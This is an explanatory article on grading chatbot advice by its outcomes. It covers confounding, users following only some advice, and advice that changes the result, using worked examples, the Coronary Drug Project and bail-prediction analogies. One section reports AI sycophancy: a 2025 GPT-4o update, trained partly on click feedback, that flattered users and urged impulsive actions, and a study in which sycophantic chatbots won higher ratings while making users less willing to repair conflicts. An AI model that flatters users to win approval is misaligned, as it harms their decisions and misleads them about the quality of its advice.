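# Grading AI advice by its outcomes when users follow only some of it and the advice itself changes what happens

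## What it means to grade advice by its outcome

To grade advice by its outcome is to score it according to what happened afterwards. People have long judged doctors and stockbrokers this way, and they now judge AI systems this way too, because many people bring them personal decisions. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a large sample of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and 26% of those conversations concerned work and careers.

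Suppose a user is unhappy in her job. The chatbot tells her to apply for a post at another firm and predicts that she will earn more within six months. She applies, gets the post, and is earning more six months later. Most people would call that good advice. The result could count in favour of three different things, and one of them can be good even if another is not.

One thing to grade is the forecast. The chatbot correctly predicted that her pay would rise, which can be checked on her payslip. Another is the recommended action, which was good only if applying left her better off than staying would have. If her old employer was about to promote her, she could be earning more than before and still have chosen badly. A third is the effect of giving the advice. If she had already decided to apply, the advice made no difference, even if it was right.

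### From advice to action to outcome

Let Z be the advice, with Z = 1 if the chatbot tells the user to apply and Z = 0 if it does not. D is the user's action, with D = 1 if she applies and D = 0 if she stays. Y is the outcome, here her yearly pay after six months. Z affects Y through D. Uptake is whether the user does what the advice recommends.

Evaluations often leave out the decision that links advice to its outcome. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of predictive tools for courts, hospitals and welfare offices mostly check predictions against outcomes and ignore the decisions in between. They want evaluators to study separately how the tool changes decisions, how decisions change outcomes, and how the tool changes outcomes overall. The decision-makers they discuss are judges and caseworkers, but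 the steps are the same when a chatbot user decides.

A potential outcome is what would happen to a given person under given advice and a given action, whether or not anyone ever observes it. Write it Y(z, d). Then Y(1, 1) is the user's pay if the chatbot tells her to apply and she does, Y(0, 1) is her pay if she applies unprompted, and Y(1, 0) and Y(0, 0) are her pay if she stays, with and without the advice. Write D(z) for the action she would take under advice z. For a user who received the advice, each grade is now a different calculation:

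- **The forecast:** the predicted outcome compared with Y(1, D(1)), which is what in fact happened.
- **The action:** Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the difference that applying makes.
- **Giving the advice:** Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0)), the difference that the chatbot's advice makes, whatever she then does.

Suppose she earned £40,000 at the start and earns £46,000 six months after applying. Assume for now that the advice can affect her pay only by getting her to apply. At least four situations fit these facts.

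| Her pay had she stayed | Without the advice she would have | Forecast of higher pay | Effect of applying | Effect of giving the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | stayed | right | +£6,000 | +£6,000 |
| £40,000 | applied anyway | right | +£6,000 | none |
| £50,000 | stayed | right | −£4,000 | −£4,000 |
| £50,000 | applied anyway | right | −£4,000 | none |

In every row, an observer sees advice, an application and £46,000. The rows differ only in the first two columns, which describe things that never happened. We can observe only one of a person's potential outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and following the same user more closely does not solve it.

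### Confounders and randomisation

Researchers can grade the action by comparing groups of users. They want to know how much applying, rather than staying, changes users' pay on average. The obvious estimate is the average pay of those who applied minus the average pay of those who stayed. This works only if the two groups would have had the same average pay had everyone made the same choice.

A confounder biases the comparison because it influences both uptake and outcome. For example, a user with a scarce skill may be more willing to apply when a chatbot suggests it, and she would probably have earned well wherever she worked. The comparison then attributes her high pay to applying, when part of it is due to her skill. If the researchers have recorded people's skills, they can compare people with similar skills. But for the comparison to be sound, they need to do this for every confounder,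 so that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice to apply is as good as random. Liu and colleagues stress that researchers cannot confirm this from the data, since there may be a confounder that nobody recorded.

Some popular evidence has no comparison group. Fortune (2025) reported a survey in which about a quarter of Generation Z said they had followed career advice from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and were glad they had, while only 3% regretted it. These respondents informally graded the advice by its outcome, but the survey doesn't show whether they would have done just as well by asking a relative.

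Randomisation deals with confounders by assigning people to groups by chance. If a coin flip decides which users a chatbot advises, people with scarce skills will be split roughly equally between the two groups, as will people with any other trait, including traits nobody measured. If average outcomes later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from whatever the coin flip assigned.

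What a trial's outcome can grade depends on what was randomly assigned. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships and the rest about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of the first group said they had followed the advice (64.8% of those who had talked about careers), but their well-being was no better than that of the hobby group. Because the conversation topic was randomised, this comparison grades giving the advice, and the result is disappointing, although 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following some advice. The comparison does not grade the actions people took, because following the advice was not randomised, and the motivation that makes someone follow advice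 may also make them feel better.

### When the grades disagree

Suppose a chatbot tells a user not to resign until he has a signed contract, because the new firm is likely to withdraw its offer. He resigns without one, and the firm withdraws the offer. The forecast was correct and the recommended action was the better one, but giving the advice achieved nothing because he did not follow it.

Liu and colleagues point out that even a tool that perfectly predicted how each person would respond to each option would change no outcomes if the people deciding ignored it. They mention a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a tool that suggested the employment programme estimated to help each jobseeker most, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

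People can also consider well-informed advice and get little from it. The University of Oxford reported that language models that excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge did not help members of the public handle medical problems any better than traditional methods. The finding comes from a randomised trial. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, nearly 1,300 participants read medical scenarios, tried to identify the condition and chose a course of action.

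Informative advice may still make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person who reads AI advice and then decides how much more information is worth gathering. The advice can make her confident enough to stop looking even when it is not precise enough to replace what she would have found. For example, a jobseeker might read a fairly accurate summary of a company and so never call the two former employees she knows. In medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues that a model's accuracy in a validation study does not show whether patients do better once doctors act on its predictions, and that an accurate model can do harm by helping to bring about the bad outcome it predicts.

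### Luck

Even a grader who knows which of the three things is at issue learns little from one case, because the result of a decision usually depends on something uncertain that the decision-maker can't control. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) concludes that outcomes directly measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A person choosing between two employers rarely has that much information.

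A single good result is weak evidence that advice was sound. If sound career advice leads to a good result 60% of the time and poor advice 40% of the time, a user who has no idea which kind she received should raise her probability that the advice was sound from 50% to 60% after seeing a good result. A hundred independent cases provide much stronger evidence, since an adviser whose advice was always sound would produce 50 or fewer good results only about 3% of the time. More cases therefore reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove confounding. Confounding biases every batch of data in the same direction, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

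Luck also distorts how people grade users. Some studies of reliance on AI count it as a mistake when a person sticks to her own judgement and the AI's recommendation turns out to be right. Liu and colleagues object that, given what she knew at the time, her own judgement may well have been more likely to be right.

### Why developers want outcomes anyway

People like some bad advice, so asking them on the spot whether they liked it is an unreliable way to grade it, though much easier than tracking outcomes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic version, which endorsed what they had done, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than the other participants rated theirs. They also trusted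 it more and were more inclined to use it again, but they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o. The model's training had included a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that trial users seemed to like the new version, and that the company released it although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The update was markedly more sycophantic, even validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The company thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem and that the click-based signal probably made it worse.

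Counting how often users accept suggestions has a similar defect. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), on assistants that offer help unasked, points out that rewarding acceptance favours moments when a suggestion is easy to accept and may overlook people who would have benefited from help.

The clearest case for waiting to grade advice until its outcome is known comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated result of the purchase. A language model acted as the evaluator for both. Then 200 people used one of the two chatbots to choose products whose features they could not see. Users of the first chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 immediately but 2.65 after learning whether the product met their requirements, and 64% regretted their decision.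 Users of the second rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 in hindsight, and 23% regretted their decision. *RLHS* argues that an immediate rating depends on the user's guess about how things will turn out, which the chatbot can influence by being too optimistic.

Experts can judge the advice instead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated answers to people's questions about everyday well-being. In one task, they ranked the answers by long-term impact, imagining that the person followed the advice consistently for the next few months. Experts are presumably harder to flatter than the person with the problem, but their rankings are still forecasts, and they assume that the person follows the advice.

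So developers have turned to what happens later. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, and in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) it ranks whether users did what they came to do above time spent or clicks. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next, and it wants to follow up with users after they receive guidance.

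### Selective uptake and performative effects

In the shopping experiment, whether a television had the required resolution didn't depend on what the chatbot said. Advice about careers, health and friendships can change what happens, and a developer who grades it by results faces two problems.

Selective uptake is a form of confounding in which whether people follow the advice depends on things that also affect the outcome, such as motivation or health. A performative effect is a change in the outcome caused by giving the prediction or advice.

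Selective following and advice that changes the outcome can each occur without the other. If career advice has no effect on pay, but ambitious people, who tend to earn more, are more likely to follow it, followers will still out-earn non-followers and the advice will look good. Even if a coin flip decides who acts on the advice, so that ambition plays no part, the prediction may still change the result. A user who reads that she is a strong candidate may be more confident at the interview, which makes Y(1, 1) higher than Y(0, 1). Advice can also change the result through the action itself. For example, if a chatbot warns a user that she may be made redundant and she finds another job in time, the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

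When a forecast changes the event it was supposed to predict, this performative effect contaminates any score of the forecast's accuracy. The same effect is the quantity to measure if the aim is to find out whether giving the advice did any good.

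## Why people who follow advice differ from people who do not

People who follow advice may differ from those who don't in ways that would have led to different results even without the advice. Comparing the two groups can therefore produce a large error in estimating the advice's effect. For example, completely useless advice could appear to have a large effect.

A chatbot gives 1,000 users the same career advice. Of them, 600 are motivated and have a 70% chance of doing well over the next year. The other 400 are unmotivated and have a 30% chance. Following the advice does not change either group's chance, but 80% of the motivated users follow it, compared with 20% of the unmotivated users.

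| | Followers | Of whom do well | Non-followers | Of whom do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated (600) | 480 | 336 | 120 | 84 |
| Unmotivated (400) | 80 | 24 | 320 | 96 |
| All (1,000) | 560 | 360 (64%) | 440 | 180 (41%) |

The advice appears to raise a user's chance of doing well by 23 percentage points, but the whole gap arises because 85.7% of followers are motivated, compared with 27.3% of non-followers. Motivation raises the chance of doing well by 40 percentage points, and multiplying the 58.4-point difference between the groups by 0.4 gives about 23 points. The gap would vanish if motivation affected only whether people follow the advice or only whether they do well.

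A gap like this can also make harmful advice look helpful. If following the advice lowered everyone's chance of doing well by 10 percentage points, 54% of followers would do well, which is still 13 points more than non-followers. Followers would do worse than non-followers only if the advice lowered their chances by more than 23 points.

### A trial of advice from GPT-4o

Luettgau and colleagues found the same kind of gap among real users in a trial that compared conversations about personal problems with conversations about hobbies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the trial in July 2025. The conversations about problems had eight versions, which differed in whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps, and whether the model had access to personal details such as the participant's questionnaire answers.

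The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, and combined several standard questionnaires into one score. About 95% of participants returned for the last session. By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group had received about two suggestions for every five exchanges.

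Among people who had discussed a problem, well-being rose by 0.11 more in those who followed the advice than in those who did not (95% interval 0.06 to 0.15, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well). This does not by itself show that the advice worked, because the gap was at least as large in the hobby group, at 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28), and hobby tips are unlikely to solve problems such as those at work. Well-being did not differ detectably between the two randomised groups (it was 0.02 lower in those who had discussed a problem, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

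Luettgau and colleagues consider three possible explanations for this pattern. One is selective uptake, in which people who are ready to change something in their lives tend both to act on suggestions of any kind and to feel better a few weeks later. Another is that following an AI's advice is good for people regardless of the subject. The third is that participants who report following the advice also report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

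The trial doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because both groups received advice and most people in both groups followed some. The share of people who followed advice was 16 percentage points higher in the group that discussed problems. If following advice raised well-being by 0.11, that group's average would be only about 0.02 higher than the other group's. This difference is well inside the interval, so the trial is only weak evidence about whether following advice is worthwhile.

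The study has other limits too. In the same session, participants reported both their well-being and how much of the advice they had followed, and someone who feels better may remember having followed more. Each person had a single conversation with a model version from May 2024, which is far behind current systems. A filter also removed potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it. Two to three weeks is a short time for career advice to show results, since few people change jobs that quickly.

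### The Coronary Drug Project

The best-known case of selective uptake is a comparison among men who all took a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, in a medical trial called the Coronary Drug Project. Between 1966 and 1969 the trial enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to one of five drug treatments or the placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, lowers blood fats but made little difference to deaths. Within five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to it had died, compared with 20.9% of the placebo group.

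In the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their capsules died, against 24.6% of those who took fewer. In the placebo group, the figures were 15.1% and 28.2%, according to a comparison published in 1980. Placebo capsules could not have caused that difference of 13 percentage points, so the clofibrate figures alone don't show that the drug saves the lives of people who take it. Adjusting the placebo figures for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, still left a gap of 9.4 points. The men in the trial were also more reliable than most patients, since they had to take at least 80% of their placebo pills in a two-month test period before they could join.

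Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, asked whether better methods could remove the gap in death rates between men who took their placebo regularly and men who did not. They repeated the 1980 analysis, then changed it in steps. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, used a method that also accounted for when each man died.

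| Analysis of the placebo group | Extra deaths among men who did not take their pills (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 method repeated, unadjusted | 14.3 | 10.8 to 17.8 |
| 1980 method repeated, adjusted for characteristics at the start | 10.9 | 7.5 to 14.4 |
| New rule for missed visits, unadjusted | 11.0 | 6.5 to 15.6 |
| New rule, adjusted for characteristics at the start | 7.0 | 2.7 to 11.2 |
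| New rule, also adjusted for health during the trial | 2.5 | −2.1 to 7.0 |
| 2018 method, with both adjustments | 0.01 | −12.2 to 13.2 |

The 1980 analysis assumed that a man who missed a clinic visit had taken no pills since his last one. This matters because men who had missed their previous visit were dying at 1.8 times the rate of the others, so the analysis counted men who were about to die as not taking their pills. Murray and Hernán instead assumed that a man who missed a visit was still taking his pills as he had been at his last one. They dropped him from the analysis if he missed three visits in a row, which removed 217 men.

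The other change accounts for illness that develops during the trial. A man who was fairly well in 1967 might develop heart failure in 1969, stop taking his pills because of it, and die the next year. Nothing recorded in 1967 would show this. But the clinics saw the men every four months and kept recording their symptoms, other medicines and smoking. Murray and Hernán used these records to reweight the men according to how likely each was to keep taking his pills, given his health and past behaviour. In their data, men who had heart failure, had angina or smoked tended to take fewer pills.

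The 2018 estimate is closest to zero, but it is weak evidence that the gap has gone, because its interval is wide enough to include the 10.9 points that needed explaining. Even before any adjustment, the 2018 method gave a gap of 9.6 points with an interval from −7.0 to 28.9, so it could not have detected the original gap either. The method is imprecise partly because it stops counting a man as soon as he starts or stops taking his pills. Other versions of the 2018 analysis, which kept such men in, gave gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points.

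The 2016 estimate of 2.5 points is more informative because its interval excludes the 1980 result, but it depends on the rule for missed visits. With the old rule and all the new adjustments, the estimate is 7.6 points (2.0 to 13.1). Murray and Hernán have a good reason to reject the old rule, since it can count patients as not taking their pills because they are close to death. Anyone grading a chatbot's advice must make a similar choice about users who stop replying. Counting them all as having ignored the advice could move people whose lives are going badly into the comparison group, making the advice look better than it is.

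### Whether to compare followers with non-followers at all

Many researchers concluded from the 1980 result that nobody should grade a treatment by comparing people who took it with people who did not. Curt Furberg defends this view in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* and recommends comparing the groups as randomised, whatever people then did. This measures the effect of offering the treatment. Joseph Bell had already done this in a 1941 test of a whooping cough vaccine, comparing whole groups of children, including those in the vaccine group who never had the injection.

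Furberg points out that the finding has been repeated many times. In a trial of aspirin after a heart attack, about 22% of the patients who took few of their pills died, compared with 5% to 6% of those who took most of them, and the figures were almost the same for aspirin and placebo. Comparing only the patients in each group who took their pills doesn't solve the problem, because patients on a real drug may stop due to side effects, while patients on a placebo may stop because they feel no benefit.

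He also cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. People who reliably took a placebo had 0.56 times the odds of dying compared with those who did not, and the figure for real drugs was 0.55. With harmful drugs, however, reliable patients had almost three times the odds of dying (2.90, with an interval from 1.04 to 8.11). A treatment can evidently do enough harm to outweigh reliable patients' initial advantage, but a less harmful one could still look safe.

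Murray and Hernán conclude instead that the comparison can work when researchers have rich data on people's health before and during the trial. They argue that it is needed because patients want to know what a drug will do if they take it. When many people in a trial don't take the drug, comparing the randomised groups makes its benefits and harms look smaller. Russo, Siefkas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the effect of pravastatin versus usual care under full adherence*, applied this approach to a trial of a cholesterol drug. The original analysis had found no reduction in deaths, but they estimated that the drug would reduce deaths among people who took it throughout.

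In other trials, patients' measured traits explained little of the difference in outcomes between those who took their placebo reliably and those who did not. *Adherence to placebo and mortality* examined a trial of a beta blocker and found that patients who took at least 75% of their placebo pills died at 0.61 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for all the available medical and psychological variables did not change this. *Placebo adherence and its association with morbidity and mortality* (Avins, Pressman and colleagues, 2010) found a figure of 0.52 in each of two heart trials, and adjusting for age, smoking, blood pressure, alcohol and education barely altered it. These variables may have missed changes in health during the trials, which were very important in the Coronary Drug Project. Or the relevant trait may be something like carefulness, which clinics rarely measure. *Why is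 greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study that linked taking medicine reliably to fewer road and workplace accidents.

A placebo group provides a way to test the adjustment. Murray, Claggett and colleagues (2020), in *Adherence-adjustment in placebo-controlled randomized trials*, suggest checking whether people who took their placebo still do better after the adjustment than people who did not. If they do, the data leave out some relevant difference between the two sets of people, and researchers should not trust the same adjustment in the group that took the real drug. The hobby conversations in the GPT-4o trial could provide a similar but imperfect test. Murray and Hernán warn that the test assumes the placebo has no effect, which is more plausible for deaths than for pain. That assumption is also doubtful for well-being, since acting on a suggestion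 about a hobby might cheer someone up.

Comparing randomised groups is the safer default for AI advice, because developers seldom have data as rich as the Coronary Drug Project's. A chatbot's records contain what the user chose to mention, which may be a poor guide to her motivation. Even a fairly good measure of the right trait leaves most of the bias. Suppose a questionnaire correctly classifies 80% of the motivated users in the earlier example and 80% of the unmotivated ones. The developer compares followers with non-followers within each of the two groups the questionnaire identifies, then averages the two gaps, weighted by group size. The useless advice still appears to raise the chance of doing well by 17 percentage points, compared with 23 without this adjustment.

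### Selection on prognosis, on expected benefit and on private knowledge

Motivation in that example is a reason to follow advice that also predicts doing well without it. People have other reasons, which distort the grade in other ways. To see how, suppose everyone receives the advice, so that Y(1, 1) is a user's outcome if she follows it and Y(1, 0) her outcome if she does not. The gap in average outcome between followers and non-followers is the sum of two quantities:

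- **The effect on followers:** the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) among people who followed the advice.
- **The head start:** the average of Y(1, 0) among followers minus the average of Y(1, 0) among non-followers.

In the example of the 1,000 users, the effect on followers is zero and the head start is 23 points.

**Selection on prognosis** means that uptake depends on how well people would do anyway, so followers might have done better or worse than non-followers even without the advice. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people with a persistent cough to see a doctor, and seeing one raises everyone's chance of recovering within a month by 10 points. Half of them are seriously ill and have a 40% chance of recovering without a doctor, while the other half have an 80% chance. The seriously ill are more frightened, so 80% of them follow the advice, compared with 20% of the others. Then 58% of followers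 recover, compared with 72% of non-followers, so the advice appears harmful even though following it improves everyone's chance of recovery.

**Selection on expected benefit** means that people follow advice when they expect to gain from it. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers each have a 50% chance of finding work without a recommended course, and the course would raise that chance by 20 percentage points for half of them and not at all for the rest. If 80% of those who would benefit take the course, and 20% of those who would not, 66% of followers and 50% of non-followers find work. Both groups had the same chance without the course, so the 16-point gap correctly measures its effect on followers. But it would be a mistake to apply that figure to everyone, because the course would raise the chance of finding work by an average of 10 points across all users and only 4 points among non-followers.

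Economists call it essential heterogeneity when an action's effect varies with unmeasured confounders. *How does a local instrumental variable method perform across settings* describes this as a major concern in health care, because some of a patient's risk factors usually go unrecorded.

It is hard to guess whether people who follow advice gain more or less from it than others would. *The impact of home- and community-based services on life satisfaction* studies care services for older people and estimates that users gained more than non-users would have. *Estimating the heterogeneous health and well‐being returns to social participation* found the reverse for social activities. Taking part would raise life satisfaction by an estimated 2.17 points for the average person, but by only 1.16 points for those who did take part. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.64,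 and they rely on statistical models of why people choose to participate. If advice is like social participation in this respect, grading it by its effect on followers would understate how useful it could be, because the people it would help most are ignoring it.

**Selection on private knowledge** occurs when a user ignores advice because she knows something that makes it wrong in her case. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people to apply for jobs elsewhere. The advice is right for 800 of them, who have a 70% chance of doing well if they apply and 50% if they stay. The other 200 have heard that they are about to be promoted but do not tell the chatbot. They have an 80% chance of doing well if they stay and 30% if they apply, so all 200 stay. Of the 800, 600 apply and 200 stay for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

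Of the users who applied, 70% did well, compared with 65% of those who stayed. This 5-point gap makes the advice look almost useless, although applying raised the followers' chances by 20 points. The gap is small because the people who rightly ignored the advice did so well by staying. But the followers' 70% success rate makes the advice look too good, because it leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong. If everyone had applied, only 62% of the 1,000 users would have done well, and if nobody had applied, 56% would have. With users free to ignore the advice, 68% did well.

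Selection on private knowledge is an extreme form of selection on benefit, but it is harder to correct. A developer can often record some of the things that predict who will gain, such as a jobseeker's qualifications, but private knowledge is by definition missing from the records. *Assessing the properties of patient-specific treatment effect estimates from causal forest algorithms* simulates this problem with 50,000 patients. In some versions, the people choosing the treatment know six characteristics that affect how well it will work, while the researchers can see only four.

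### Who follows AI advice

Experiments with AI advice suggest that all three kinds of selection occur, and that users are often wrong about when to ignore advice. In the GPT-4o trial, younger people, religious people and those with more experience of chatbots were more likely to follow the advice. People who discussed their health followed it more often (73.0%) than people who discussed their careers (64.8%). Participants with moderately severe problems followed it most often, and those who called their problem very severe followed it least often (62%). If people with very severe problems also recover more slowly, the advice would look better than it is, because they make up a smaller share of followers than of non-followers.

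Users can also influence the advice by what they say in the conversation. Luettgau and colleagues note that a person's motivation may affect what she tells the chatbot, and therefore what it suggests, as well as whether she acts on the suggestion. The followers in such a study may therefore have received different advice from the non-followers, a problem that doesn't arise when a doctor gives every patient identical capsules.

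Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, avoided this problem by fixing the advice in advance. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension between 11 investment products, with a small bonus that depended on how the chosen portfolio did in a simulation. They then randomly assigned each participant one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and let participants change their choices. Because the assignment was random, comparing the two groups' final portfolios shows how much the advice influenced them. On average, the difference between the groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations (30% to 43%).

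Among participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average they went only about halfway. They also made changes that the AI had not suggested, which may account for part of the outcome. Anyone grading such advice by its outcome has to decide how much of it a person must follow to count as a follower, as the Coronary Drug Project did with its 80% rule. A different threshold could give a different grade.

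In the pension study, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way from their original portfolio to the recommended one, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about these beliefs after participants had made their choices, so some participants may have been justifying what they had done. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that people who ignore advice have information the AI lacks. Choi and colleagues also cite work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, who found that when people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's, the weight they give each barely depends on which is better informed.

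People whose portfolios were weaker than the recommended one changed them more than other participants did, but they did not end up significantly closer to the recommendation. This only slightly supports selection on benefit. Choi and colleagues mention an earlier field study of financial advice in which the investors who stood to gain most were often the least likely to obtain or follow it. Their own study used a hypothetical balance and models from spring 2024, and people may behave differently with real savings.

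The system can also add to the selection by withholding advice. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), real systems may do this because the model is uncertain, the task is difficult or the user has certain characteristics. To study how people react to such a system, the experiment withheld advice from some participants on two of eight tasks, chosen at random. Outside an experiment, the tasks that come with advice may be the easier ones, and good results would then partly reflect that.

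*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in Kenya that gave a random selection of small business owners access to an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and the difference seems to come from which suggestions they chose to carry out.

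The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes some of those choices. The stronger owners tended to adapt the advice to their own business. One used the assistant to plan backup power for blackouts, and another began selling gaming accessories in a cybercafe. Weaker owners more often made generic changes that sounded sensible but could reduce their margins or add costs. The two groups differed in how well they were likely to do without the advice and in how much they gained from it. Comparing strong owners who used the assistant with weak owners who did not would therefore exaggerate the assistant's benefits, both by counting the strong owners' head start as an effect of the advice and by treating their gains as typical.

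## What usage records can show about advice that was not followed

Developers can't always run a trial, but they have records of past conversations. At best, these show what the chatbot advised, what the user did and how things turned out, but never how things would have turned out if the user had done something else.

### Bail and medical tests

Courts have a similar gap in their records. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether he will return for his hearing, but the court finds out only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, or "label". *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the data as coming from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

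Researchers testing whether an algorithm could predict better than judges can check its predictions only on defendants whom judges released, and judges may have seen things that the files leave out. For example, a judge might release young defendants only if their families come to court to support them, and those defendants might nearly always return for later hearings. If the algorithm's data include age but not who was in the courtroom, it would rate young defendants as safe to release, including those the judge was right to detain.

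Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. The algorithm picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, and the researchers count how many of the remaining 70 failed to return. They know these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 70. They then compare the count with the number who failed to return among the strict judge's 70. The comparison is fair if the two judges receive similar cases, for example because cases are assigned at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) credits this method with showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

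Contraction is hard to apply to a chatbot. Each user decides only her own case, unlike a judge, who decides hundreds, so no lenient decision-maker has records that could supply the missing outcomes.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. To measure what share of cancers a new test detects, they need a definitive check such as a biopsy, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose test looked suspicious. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalysed data on diaphanography, a breast cancer test that shines light through the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy, and among those 88 the test had detected 79% of the cancers. After correction for verification bias, the estimate fell to 29%.

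The percentages imply that 37 of the 67 patients with a positive result had a biopsy, compared with 51 of the 833 with a negative result. The biopsies found 26 cancers in the first group and 7 in the second, a detection rate of 79% among biopsied patients. Each biopsied patient with a negative result represents about 16 patients with that result, so the 7 missed cancers represent about 114. By the same reasoning, the 26 detected cancers represent about 47, so the estimated detection rate for all patients is 47 out of 161, or 29%.

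This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 18% to 55% by one method, because it depends heavily on seven cancers. It also assumes that doctors ordered biopsies based on the test result alone. If they tended to pick patients with a negative result who also had a lump, extrapolating from the seven cancers overstates how many the test missed. In a second dataset, on a liver scan, doctors had verified the diagnosis for about half of the patients, and the correction lowered the detection rate only from 90% to 84%.

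### Users who never report back

A court at least learns what happened to the defendants it released, but a chatbot's developer often doesn't know the outcomes even for users who followed the advice.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, looked for users' decisions in 317 stored conversations with commercial AI assistants. These contained 67 distinct requests for help with a purchase, most often a hotel or a trip. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of the 67. Users wrote more about the same purchase in only 18, usually to ask for prices, other options or cancellation terms. Nobody reported buying anything or giving up on buying. One user rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away, but may well have booked another hotel.

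Tannenbaum concludes from this evidence that the share of requests that led to a purchase could be anything from 0% to 100%. The sample is small and unrepresentative. His company had selected the conversations for business research, they date from 2023 to 2025, and an AI assistant labelled them without a human checking the labels. Reports about career advice are probably even rarer, since people can book a hotel the same day but may take months to change jobs.

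Surveys can ask people whether they followed advice, but the answers don't give a success rate per conversation. Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey of US adults in which 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. If someone asks for shopping advice m times and has an independent probability q of buying each time, the probability that they buy at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With m at 20, a q of just over 4% would produce the survey's figure.

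Ratings come from a small, unrepresentative group of users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that people leave feedback on a language model when they are delighted or, far more often, when something went wrong. It cites a system whose feedback suggested a quality of 34% when the true figure was 83%. If these are shares of good answers, users who received a bad answer must have been more than nine times as likely to leave feedback as those who received a good one.

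Reports of how advice turned out could be biased in the other direction. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 560 followed the advice, and 360 of those did well. Suppose 20% of the 360 tell the chatbot how it went, but only 5% of the other 200 do. The developer then receives 72 good reports and 10 bad ones, a success rate of 88%, when the true rate is 64%.

Knowing each user's motivation would not fix this, because reporting depends on the outcome itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that this kind of missing data can bias estimates from past records, although other gaps do not. To measure how reporting depends on outcomes, the developer could contact a random sample of users who followed the advice and make sure that nearly all of them answer. If 64% of the sample did well, compared with 88% of those who reported unprompted,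 she can calculate that users who do well are about four times as likely to report. She can then correct other unprompted reports, provided that the users who sent them have similar reporting habits.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

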